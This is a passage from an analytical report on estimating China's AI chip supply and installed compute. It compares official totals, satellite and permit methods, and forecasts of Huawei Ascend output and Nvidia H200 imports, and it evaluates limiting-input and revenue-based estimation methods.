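The agreement between the official total and the independent estimates is encouraging but could be partly luck. Owners of smuggled chips may not report them, and without those chips the independent estimates fall to about 1.3 to 1.4 million H100e before any allowance for delays. Number formats could also inflate the official total. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 0.99 EFLOPS in FP16 but can advertise 1.98 EFLOPS in FP8. If a fifth of the official total were FP8 figures reported as FP16, the true total would be 10% lower. Pilz and colleagues found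 that Chinese announcements often omit the format, so local reports could easily contain this mistake.

Officials can monitor much of the capacity directly, which makes large-scale fabrication less likely. In March 2026, a national platform that monitors computing resources was connected to 1.37 million of the 1.88 million PFLOPS, or 73%. The figure for the other 27%, about half a million H100e, presumably comes from reports by owners or local governments.

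The official data also suggest why lists of clusters include so little Chinese computing power. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) summarises a government report that counts 1,129 monitored facilities. Even if these held the entire national total at the end of 2025, they would average only about 1,400 H100e each, below the threshold Pilz and colleagues applied in March 2025. Some are far larger. GMT8 Press' *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026) reports 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards. But many of the monitored facilities must be too small for anyone abroad to notice.

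The United States has no equivalent national total. Private companies own most of the equipment and measure it in different ways, so American figures have to come from lists, sales or customs data.

### How much of the installed compute is idle?

Official totals count an installed chip in full even if nobody uses it. The Chinese government wants to make spare computing power available through a national network, but the facilities it monitored could offer only 110,000 PFLOPS for central scheduling at the end of 2025, or 7% of the national total, according to CCPIT. The other 93% may have been in use, because companies such as Alibaba have no reason to let the government schedule chips they need.

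A second ChinaTalk article started from demand and made an explicit guess about idle chips. In it, Nick Corvino estimated that Chinese chatbots, recommendation systems and other services needed 237,000 H100e working continuously. He divided this by 55%, because deployed chips often wait for work, and added a training pool of 128,000, for an installed minimum of about 558,000. He then divided by 20%, his assumed share of all China's AI chips that are working at any moment, to get 2.8 million H100e.

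The last step corrects for idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes some. In Corvino's model, an average of about 271,000 H100e is at work, including training. Dividing that by 20%, the share of compute at work, gives 1.4 million. His full range for that share is 10% to 30%, which gives between 0.9 and 2.7 million. The same workload would use about 17% of China's installed compute, going by the official total for the end of 2025. That figure is very rough, because Corvino had little information on surveillance, military use and companies' own systems.

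Reports of empty Chinese data centres have no bearing on EFLOPS totals, because a hall without chips adds nothing to them. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) call the belief that China's data centres are empty a "lazy" assumption. They mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and report that the largest corporate tenant leases a fifth of national capacity. China AI Dispatch's *The Toolmaker's Cut* reports that in mid-2026 the Chinese chip designers Moore Threads and Hygon both attributed their rising sales to demand for compute that was outrunning supply. Both companies have an interest in saying so, but their revenue did grow, by 135% to 149% at Moore Threads.

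Idle chips and shortages can exist together. Small centres could have spare capacity while large clusters are full, because a developer who needs 10,000 linked chips to train a model gains little from 100 chips in each of 100 centres.

Import records can overstate the usable compute in other countries too. Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI used in its smuggling estimate, suggests that Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. Even a busy cluster runs well below its published speed. Pilz and colleagues assume that the largest training runs, most of them American, achieve 40% of the theoretical maximum. National totals in EFLOPS or H100e do not account for this loss in any country, so it has little effect on comparisons unless one country's chips lose much more than another's.

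### What satellites, permits and power can show

Large data centres are hard to hide because they produce so much heat. Epoch AI looks in satellite images for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse. Free, low-resolution images show when land clearing starts and roofs go on, but identifying the cooling equipment requires images sharp enough to count its fans.

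Epoch AI then estimates how much heat the equipment can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates the power available to them:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power that servers and network equipment use, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed a pumping capacity that converts to almost exactly the same figure.

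The method can fail badly if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 GW for the Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon buildings can each house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious external fans. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Air-pollution permits help in estimating a data centre's power where local governments publish them. Owners of backup diesel generators usually need such a permit, which lists the number and size of the generators. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but increasingly falls short of it at the largest AI data centres. Combining sources narrows the error. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, estimates of total power from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on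 147 MW.

Turning power into chips takes another formula:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The overheads cover processors, memory, networking and other equipment around the AI chips. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025. Each chip draws 700 W, and Pilz and colleagues multiply this by 2.03 to account for the other equipment, which gives 284 MW of IT power. Cooling and electrical losses raise the site's total to 313 MW. With the combined overhead of 1.74 that Epoch AI uses for some servers, 284 MW would imply 233,000 chips, 17% more than the site had.

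The type of chip matters more. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 MW of IT power for AI, almost the same as Colossus had in early 2025. But Huawei's chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's, so the campus has much less compute than 200,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye put it at about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, the much larger site that followed. The power figure is an upper estimate because they inferred from Huawei's documents that a large part of the campus is for AI.

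China's chips generally seem to use more power for the same compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites Epoch AI's ownership data for a Chinese share of about 11% of world AI compute measured in gigawatts. The share is just over 5% in H100e, which implies that China's chips use roughly twice as much power per H100e as the world average. Using the world average to convert Chinese data-centre power into compute would therefore overestimate China's compute by about a factor of two.

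Total data-centre power is an even worse guide, because most data centres also run websites, payments and business software. Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 GW of capacity in China and expect 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026. If all 24 GW supplied H100s, at 700 W each and an overhead of 1.74, China would have almost 20 million H100e, more than seven times the official total for September. By these figures, US capacity is only 2.3 times China's, yet Epoch AI's customs data put US AI compute at about seven times China's.

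## Why did forecasts of China's AI chip supply miss?

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated China's supply of AI chips by a factor of four or more. In June 2025, American officials expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 Ascend accelerators that year, but IDC later counted 812,000. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS study of chip smuggling, expected legally imported Nvidia H200s to provide most of China's new compute in 2026, but few had reached the mainland by November.

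### Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output

The official figure came from Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary. In early June he estimated that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips, such as those for AI training or smartphones, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). A week later Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave a House hearing a narrower estimate that covered only Huawei's Ascend chips. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* quotes Kessler's assessment that Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascends in 2025 would be at or below 200,000, with most or all going to companies in China.

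Much higher estimates were already in print. According to the same TrendForce article, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei was set to deliver over 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs that year to customers such as ByteDance and state telecoms firms. TechNode reported in May that Mizuho had forecast 700,000. In September Patel and colleagues put the year's shipments at 805,000 and said the official figure was far off. Nvidia's 2025 report to the American government, which The Wire China reviewed, estimated that Huawei would sell 1 million chips that year.

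| Estimate | Date | Number | What it counts | Basis | Author's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho | May 2025 | 700,000 | Ascends shipped | Analyst's forecast | Advises investors |
| Wall Street Journal | By early June 2025 | Over 800,000 | 910Bs and 910Cs due for delivery | Reporting on Huawei's plans | Sells news; its sources' interests are unknown |
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 at most | Ascend production capacity | Undisclosed | Runs the export controls |
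| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | Ascends shipped | Supply-chain data and modelling | Sell research; wanted tighter controls |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 1 million | Huawei AI chips sold | Other people's estimates | Wanted permission to sell to China |
| IDC | Early 2026 | 812,000 | Huawei AI chips shipped | Market data | Sells market research |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | Ascends produced | Synthesis of other estimates | Research group; sells no chips |

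Patel and colleagues had an easier task than the others because they published two-thirds of the way through the year. The Wall Street Journal's figure was the most impressive because it was published months earlier and came very close to IDC's count.

The Commerce Department's incentives were more mixed than the table suggests. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) describes the testimony as a response to lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground, and a low forecast supported the case that the controls were working. But Kessler also told the lawmakers that China was catching up quickly, and a low forecast weakened that warning. Investing.com's *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025) reports that Kessler thought Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand.

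### Why was the official figure so low?

The gap between Kessler's figure and IDC's can't be explained by the fact that Kessler spoke of capacity and IDC counted shipments. Capacity is an upper limit on what a factory makes, so with a capacity of 200,000, Huawei could have shipped 800,000 chips only if it had started the year with 600,000 finished chips in storage. That is more than the 507,000 that Patel and colleagues estimate it shipped in all of 2024. SMIC's long production time makes the gap even harder to explain, because deliveries lag behind capacity while a fab is expanding.

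The officials may instead have counted only chips with Chinese-made dies, leaving out the stockpile that Huawei had obtained from TSMC. Epoch AI similarly suggests that the figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. The numbers can fit if JP Morgan was right to expect Chinese fabs to make 600,000 to 650,000 large dies for Huawei in 2025. With two dies in each 910C and 75% of packages surviving assembly, those would become 225,000 to 244,000 finished chips. But Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make nearly 2.5 million dies, enough for well over a million chips. The explanation holds only if JP Morgan's forecast was much closer, and nobody has published a count of SMIC's Ascend dies that would show whether it was.

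"Entirely" is probably too strong in any case, because Huawei's chips also needed HBM. CXMT was processing about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. At 16 working stacks per wafer, that is enough for 10,000 Ascend 910Cs a month. Even if CXMT had run at that rate all year, China could have made fewer than 100,000 all-Chinese 910Cs after packaging losses. The figure of 200,000 is therefore much more plausible for chips with Chinese logic dies and Korean memory than for chips with only Chinese parts.

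Nothing in the reported testimony shows that Kessler meant either. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, asked whether the 200,000 covered Huawei's advanced chips or all Chinese AI chips, and Kessler said it meant Huawei's Ascends. Ami Bera, a Democrat, later called 200,000 a surprisingly small number and asked how China was closing the gap. Kessler had an obvious opening to mention the Taiwanese dies, but in Zafar's account he turned to the two parts of American policy, selling American chips worldwide and controlling exports. His remark about where the chips would go also suggests that he was forecasting what Chinese customers would receive.

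Lutnick's earlier version can't be right as Bloomberg worded it. If the 200,000 figure had included phone processors, SMIC could have made all the chips from about 620 wafers, roughly one day's production at the lowest published estimate of China's advanced capacity.

The official figure was wrong by a factor of four as a forecast of Huawei's supply. It may have been a fair estimate of what SMIC's own dies could support, but neither official is reported to have described it that way, and lawmakers who wanted to know how many AI chips China would get had no way to adjust it.

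Six months later American officials made an error at least as large in the other direction. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. That month the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to Lutnick about press reports that the decision had rested partly on estimates that Huawei's 910C capacity would rise to "a few million" in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* compared this with an earlier report that Huawei was preparing to make 600,000. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 430,000 910Cs in 2026, so even a forecast of two million would have been nearly five times too high. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei also made a larger number of weaker 950s that year.

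SMIC could have supported about a few million 910Cs if it had used all its advanced wafers for their dies and Huawei had had unlimited memory. The officials may have mistaken this theoretical ceiling for a forecast. Both official numbers also suited the policy at the time, since the low one helped to defend the export controls and the high one helped to justify loosening them. That is a good reason to ask how officials calculated the numbers, but it doesn't prove that anyone manipulated them.

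### How much compute did 800,000 chips provide?

Some people made the opposite mistake and took the higher estimates as a sign that Huawei had almost caught up. Nvidia argued in its report that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". According to The Wire China, Nvidia gave no date for this and did not mention how much its chips and Huawei's differed in performance.

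Chris McGuire, a former national security official who helped design the export controls, compared Huawei's and Nvidia's 2025 output in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He assumed that Huawei made 800,000 910Cs and that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips, the middle of a range given by Nvidia's chief executive. About 80% of Nvidia's chips were Blackwells and the rest were older Hoppers. Huawei's total was 18% of Nvidia's by number of chips, but 5.3% by processing power, according to The Wire China's report of McGuire's result.

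If a Blackwell is worth 2.3 to 2.5 H100s, Nvidia's 4.5 million chips equal 9.2 to 9.9 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The table uses 9.5 million.

| Huawei's output in 2025 | H100e | Share of Nvidia's chips | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 910Cs | 150,000 | 4% | 1.6% |
| 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs (Epoch AI) | 530,000 | 18% | 5.6% |
| 800,000 910Cs (McGuire) | 610,000 | 18% | 6.4% |
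| 1 million 910Cs | 760,000 | 22% | 8% |

McGuire's own inputs give 6.4%, slightly more than 5.3%. The number format probably explains the difference. McGuire rates the best Nvidia chip at about five times the 910C, but the B300 is only a little over three times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so McGuire seems to have scored it in FP4, the format that gives it the largest advantage. But McGuire's scenario leaves out the weaker 910B, which made up about a quarter of Huawei's chips. These two differences roughly cancel, and a share of 5% to 6% is a sound estimate.

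McGuire compared only the largest chip company in each country, Nvidia and Huawei, and expected that including the others would widen the gap. Including them probably wouldn't change it much. McGuire estimated that Google's TPUs had about a third as much compute as Nvidia's 2025 output, and Amazon's chips add some more. But the other Chinese vendors in IDC's count shipped about 840,000 cards, and if those match the 910B, they add about half as much compute as Huawei's total.

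McGuire also underestimated Huawei, with a main scenario of 400,000 chips. The article describes 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate, but the Wall Street Journal, Mizuho and SemiAnalysis had already published forecasts of 700,000 or more. The article also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the memory shortage would limit Huawei to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, whereas Patel and colleagues had written in September that the shortage would cut output to about 300,000 in 2026. McGuire may have mistaken the year or used an older estimate. The conclusion still holds, because no estimate from 200,000 to 1 million chips gives Huawei even a tenth of Nvidia's compute.

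Larger totals would not have brought parity either. McGuire calculated that Huawei's share would fall to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 even if it made 2 million chips in the first year and 4 million in the second, because Nvidia's chips were improving much faster. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, made a similar point to The Wire China about the stockpile of two to three million TSMC-made chips that Nvidia had cited. By his count, the United States will have produced the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs in 2025 and 2026, so the stockpile equals at most 5% of that.

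### What happened to the H200s?

Grunewald forecast that in 2026 China would acquire compute equal to 320,000 Nvidia B300s, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would come from legally imported H200s and about 25% from Ascends made in China. The rest would come from smuggled chips and Ascends that foreign fabs had made for Huawei through intermediaries. At 2.5 H100e per B300, the forecast is 800,000 H100e, including 480,000 from H200s.

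American policy made Grunewald's forecast plausible. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications to export H200s case by case. The Institute for Progress study *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new rule could permit up to a million chips. The forecast needed only about half of them to arrive.

The two governments' conditions soon conflicted. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, American regulators required Chinese buyers to use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only overseas. A company that obeyed both could not use the chips anywhere. Nvidia said in its annual report that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, and it left Chinese data-centre computing out of its revenue outlook.

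Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies by May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July The Information reported that Beijing would let some companies buy limited quantities for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. In early November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and small numbers had entered China through intermediaries.

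On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October and was no longer shipping any. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion is equivalent to 96,000 H200s, a fifth of the number Grunewald expected, and some of those may be in Hong Kong too.

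The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the same price, 600,000 H200s would cost $15 billion, more than six times the sales that Kress reported. Nvidia may have sold some in earlier quarters, or it may still own many of them and not have booked the revenue. The two unnamed people who gave Reuters the number may also have overstated it.

| Source of new compute, 2026 | Grunewald's forecast (H100e) | Later evidence (H100e) |
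|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | 480,000 | Around 100,000 or fewer |
| Huawei Ascends made in China | 200,000 | 880,000, including some with foreign dies |
| Smuggled chips and foreign-made Ascends | 120,000 | No estimate yet |
| Total | 800,000 | Roughly 1 million, plus smuggled chips |

The forecast total was much more accurate than its parts. Grunewald put H200s at about five times the number that seem to have arrived, while the forecast for Huawei was less than a quarter of what Epoch AI now estimates. The two errors nearly cancelled, and the estimated total falls within Grunewald's 90% range of 375,000 to 1.5 million H100e. The forecast was wrong about which country's factories China would depend on, but an analyst who checked only the total would have judged it a success.

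The Huawei part of the forecast was probably too low because of its assumptions about memory. Grunewald expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit domestic production. The forecast of 200,000 H100 equivalents equals about 260,000 910Cs, within the 250,000 to 300,000 that Patel and colleagues had forecast from CXMT's expected output. By IDC's count, Huawei had shipped 572,000 chips by the end of June, about twice what Patel and colleagues expected for the whole year. Leftover and smuggled HBM helped Huawei exceed the forecasts, as did the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM. Patel and colleagues had assumed no smuggling and had not accounted for chips with slower memory.

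### What forecasters assumed about policy

H200s could reach China only if the US licensed their export and China allowed their import. American analysts focused on US export policy. The Institute for Progress worked out what the US rule would permit, and McGuire modelled what would happen if Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026. China had already refused to import the weaker H20, but McGuire called that "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win permission for better chips. When the US then offered better chips, China still withheld approval for large imports.

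Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million for one with Blackwells. But Beijing was willing to leave its companies short of compute to make them less dependent on American suppliers, so a sales forecast based only on demand and American licences would have been too high.

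Decisions like this are hard to fit into a single central estimate. Suppose 800,000 H200s would arrive if Beijing approved them and 50,000 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave approval a 57% chance would report an average of about 480,000, a number that neither outcome would produce. Two forecasts, one for approval and one for refusal, would have been more useful, and readers could have updated them in July when news of the limit on approvals came out.

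If Beijing also let all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong cross the border, China would gain 600,000 H100e, more than Huawei's entire 2025 output, without changing any production figure. Cards that neither government blocks could matter as much. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful card that complies with American rules, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card had only the H20's arithmetic speed, three million would add 450,000 H100e, nearly as much as Grunewald expected from H200s. That speed is only an illustration, and the orders could be cancelled or blocked.

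Policy changes have also made forecasts of imports too low. In June 2025, two months after Washington stopped sales of the H20, TrendForce expected imported chips to fall from 63% of China's AI server market in 2024 to about 42% in 2025. Washington agreed to license the H20 again in July, and by IDC's count Nvidia and AMD supplied 59% of the cards shipped that year. TrendForce's forecast of 40% for Chinese chipmakers was close to IDC's 41%, but the two figures may not cover the same chips. TrendForce's two shares leave 18% of the market unaccounted for. If that was mainly chips that cloud companies such as Alibaba design for themselves, which IDC counts as Chinese, TrendForce's forecast for domestic chips was about 58% by IDC's definition.

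### How independent is the later evidence?

Nobody has counted Huawei's chips directly, so the numbers used here to judge the 2025 forecasts are also estimates. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 is of little use as a check on SemiAnalysis because it was built from other analysts' work. For the 910C, Epoch AI relied most on SemiAnalysis, whose account was more detailed. SemiAnalysis estimated 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, while Epoch AI estimated about 200,000 and 600,000, respectively.

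Nvidia's figure isn't independent either. According to The Wire China, the company did no new modelling and cited SemiAnalysis, CSIS, Bernstein, Morgan Stanley and others. Its range for Huawei's 2024 sales, 200,000 to 450,000, matches the range of outside estimates for the 910B that Epoch AI lists, with the Financial Times at the bottom and SemiAnalysis and Bernstein at the top. Its 1 million for 2025 is higher than either firm's forecast of finished chips. It equals the number of 910Cs that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make dies for, before allowing for the memory shortage, though that could be a coincidence.

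IDC's figure of 812,000 for Huawei is the best evidence because IDC tracks shipments across the whole market. Khaleej Times, which carried the Reuters report on the data, doesn't explain how IDC arrived at it. IDC's figure for Cambricon can be checked. IDC counted about 116,000 cards, while Cambricon's annual report gives sales of 117,436 units, of which Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 were data-centre chips. IDC's count was within about 5% of that estimate, but Cambricon is a listed company that publishes its sales, and IDC may have used them. Huawei published no such figure, and IDC may have relied on the same industry contacts as everyone else.

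Forecasts that roughly agree on the number of chips can also disagree about compute. Bernstein forecast 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs for 2025. SemiAnalysis's total was only 15% higher but included many more 910Cs, the more powerful chip, so its forecast comes to about 550,000 H100e, 41% more than Bernstein's 390,000. IDC's published total doesn't separate the two models, so it can't show which mix was right. Epoch AI's 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e excludes Bernstein's figure, though that range is probably too narrow.

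China's official total for computing power is a more independent check because it is based on installed machines. For the end of 2025, it roughly matched the independent estimates, at 1.6 million H100e, once chips not yet running were left out. If Huawei had made only 200,000 chips in 2025, those estimates would have been about 1.3 million. The match favours the higher figure for Huawei's output, but only weakly, because the uncertainty about smuggled chips is several times larger than this 0.3 million difference.

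Huawei's expected revenue provides a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expected $12 billion from AI chips that year. That would be 1.7 million chips at 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) each, or 1.3 million after a 35% price rise. The evidence on H200s is firmer for sales than for deliveries, because Nvidia reported the $2.4 billion in sales to its investors, while the numbers for Hong Kong and for individual buyers come from unnamed people.

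Two estimates can also agree by accident. ChinaTalk published one estimate of China's compute based on supply and another based on demand, and both came to roughly 2.8 million H100e. Their authors worked separately, compared notes only at the end, and took the match as a sign they were on the right track, though they claimed confidence only to within an order of magnitude. But the demand estimate corrects for idle chips twice, and correcting once would make it only half the supply estimate.

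## Which combined methods hold up best?

Forecasters could have avoided the fourfold error in estimates of Huawei's 2025 output by using figures that were public that year. Three methods that combine several indicators would have put the total between 700,000 and 860,000 chips, close to IDC's later count of 812,000. A fourth, based on revenue, gives about 660,000 in hindsight. The methods fail in different ways. For China, the most dependable one adds up the chips that each source of parts can support, then checks the sum against revenue.

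### Finding the limiting input

A limiting-input model turns the idea of a binding constraint into a formula:

accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of [(D + d) ÷ dies per chip], [(H + h) ÷ stacks per chip] and P

D is the number of working logic dies made in the period, H is the number of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks made or bought, and P is the number of packages that assembly plants can start. The lowercase letters are the dies and stacks that the company takes from its stockpiles. They belong inside the brackets because stockpiled dies add nothing if memory runs out first. Only finished chips taken from storage add directly to the total.

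By September 2025, SemiAnalysis had published enough data to fill in most of this formula for Huawei. The table assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpiled memory, that 80% of packages work, and that each of the 507,000 chips of 2024 used one die and four memory stacks.

| Input | Available for 2025 | Ascend 910Cs it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2.9 million from TSMC and 2.5 million from SMIC, less 630,000 used in 2024 | 1.9 million |
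| HBM stacks | 10.4 million, less 2.5 million used in 2024 | 790,000 |
| Packaging | No published figure | Unknown |

Memory is the limiting input, which gives an estimate of 790,000 chips, or 860,000 if 152,000 of them were older 910Bs, which need half as much memory each. IDC's count falls between these two estimates.

That accuracy was partly luck. The calculation assumes that Huawei used all its memory in 2025, but the company evidently kept some for 2026. It also assumes that all the chips from 2024 drew on the same stockpile. If none of them did, the ceiling rises to more than a million. The formula gives the most that a company could make, but actual output also depends on how fast the company uses its stockpile.

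A bigger weakness of limiting-input models appeared in 2026, when Huawei beat forecasts based on Chinese HBM, partly by shipping the 950PR, which doesn't use it. These models are reliable only for a fixed chip design, so an analyst has to rerun them for each chip a company could make instead.

### Adding up the sources

Epoch AI did this for Huawei's 2026 output. It matched each source of memory to the chip that could use it, estimated how many chips each source would support, and added the results. The H100-equivalent (H100e) column below uses 0.5 for each 950 and 0.76 for each 910C.

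| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | Reported Huawei target |
| 910C | Stockpiled Korean HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 | What earlier production left over |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | Model of wafers and yields |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | Distributors' unexplained revenue |
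| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 | |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e. The difference comes from rounding the chips' speeds. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in the same year, worth 23 million H100e. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, each doing nearly seven times as much arithmetic, so Huawei's compute would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is at most 6%.

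Half of the estimated 1.5 million chips are based on one press report of a Huawei production target, which may differ from actual output. Epoch AI notes that its median agrees closely with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. But both press reports describe Huawei's own plans, so the agreement is weaker support than two separate measurements would be.

The method makes it easy to test an extreme assumption about one source. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei would smuggle ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, which would cost more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to roughly 11 million, about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also tried an optimistic case for 2030, with China's HBM wafer capacity 18 times its level at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e, at most 18%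 of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The 2030 estimate is much rougher because it depends on a chip whose specifications Huawei has not announced.

Adding up the sources of dies would also have corrected the American forecast of June 2025. By then CSIS had reported that Huawei held more than two million dies from TSMC. If Huawei made 450,000 single-die chips in 2024, the highest outside estimate, and 75% of packages survived assembly, those chips used 600,000 dies. At the same rate, the remaining 1.4 million dies were enough for 525,000 two-die 910Cs. If the official ceiling of 200,000 covered only chips with Chinese-made dies, the total was 725,000, about 11% below IDC's count.

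Reading the official figure that way is a guess. If the 200,000 already included some chips with Taiwanese dies, adding the stockpile would count them twice, which is the method's most common error. Epoch AI guards against this in its 2026 estimate by assigning each batch of memory to only one chip. But the sum will still be too low if there is a source nobody knows about.

### Dividing revenue by price

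Publicly traded companies must report their revenue, so their output can be estimated without knowing anything about their factories. You and colleagues use this method for Nvidia. They take the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing products and subtract the 1% to 5% that they attribute to software and cloud services. They then split the rest among chip models, mostly using what executives told investors, and divide each model's revenue by its price.

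Prices and product shares are uncertain, so You and colleagues repeat the calculation many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. They use the median result as the estimate and the range that contains 90% of the results as the interval.

The result can be tested against Jensen Huang's shipment figures from late 2025. In the last row of the table below, a Hopper chip counts as 1 H100e and a Blackwell as 2.3 or 2.5, depending on the version.

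| Shipped by October 2025, excluding China | Model | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, by number | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 10.3 million | 11.1 million | −7% |

The model's total is more accurate than its figures for each chip generation, probably because it counted some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue. This error affects the compute estimate more than the chip count because Hoppers are slower.

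The Hopper row is also a weaker test than it looks. You et al. later found that a bug had made their model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they intended. With the bug fixed, the model estimated more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. That was a sensible use of better evidence, but the disclosure now helps set the estimate, so it can no longer serve as an independent check.

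The division of revenue among chip models can matter more than the total revenue. For Google's TPUs, You and colleagues start from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, estimate Google's share, and infer a price per chip from the production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. In January 2026 they revised their assumptions about margins and about which TPU generations Google had bought in each quarter. Their estimate of the number of chips rose by 5%, but their estimate of total compute rose by 36%.

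Revisions like this change the world total that analysts use to calculate national shares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e, while Epoch's later ownership data gave about 20 million for the end of 2025. Some of the difference probably comes from later shipments and some from revision.

Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Amazon chip estimates, which rely on indirect evidence. For most of its estimates, the upper end of the interval is about twice the lower end. You et al. could not use the revenue method for Huawei, which did not publish its Ascend sales.

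### Does Huawei's revenue fit its chip count?

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives Huawei's AI chip revenue as $7.5 billion for 2025 and about $12 billion expected for 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. Dividing the 2025 figure by each rival estimate of output gives the average price that estimate implies.

| Estimate of 2025 output | Chips | Implied price |
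|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, upper limit | 200,000 | $37,500 |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | $10,700 |
| IDC | 812,000 | $9,200 |
| Nvidia | 1 million | $7,500 |

The official figure fails this test because it implies that Chinese buyers paid $37,500 for a chip with three-quarters of the arithmetic speed of an H100, which sold for about $25,000. The other three estimates imply plausible prices, so this test can't be used to choose between them.

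The $9,200 price looks low next to Nvidia's H20, which sold for about $11,400 in 2025 with only a fifth of the 910C's arithmetic speed, partly because Huawei's count includes the cheaper 910B. If price was proportional to the number of logic dies, and Huawei sold 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, a 910B cost about $5,400 and a 910C about $10,700. The H20 also has more memory bandwidth than the 910C. Buyers paid about $10,700 for the bandwidth of one H100 if they bought 910Cs and $9,500 if they bought H20s, so the two prices are close for companies that mainly run finished models.

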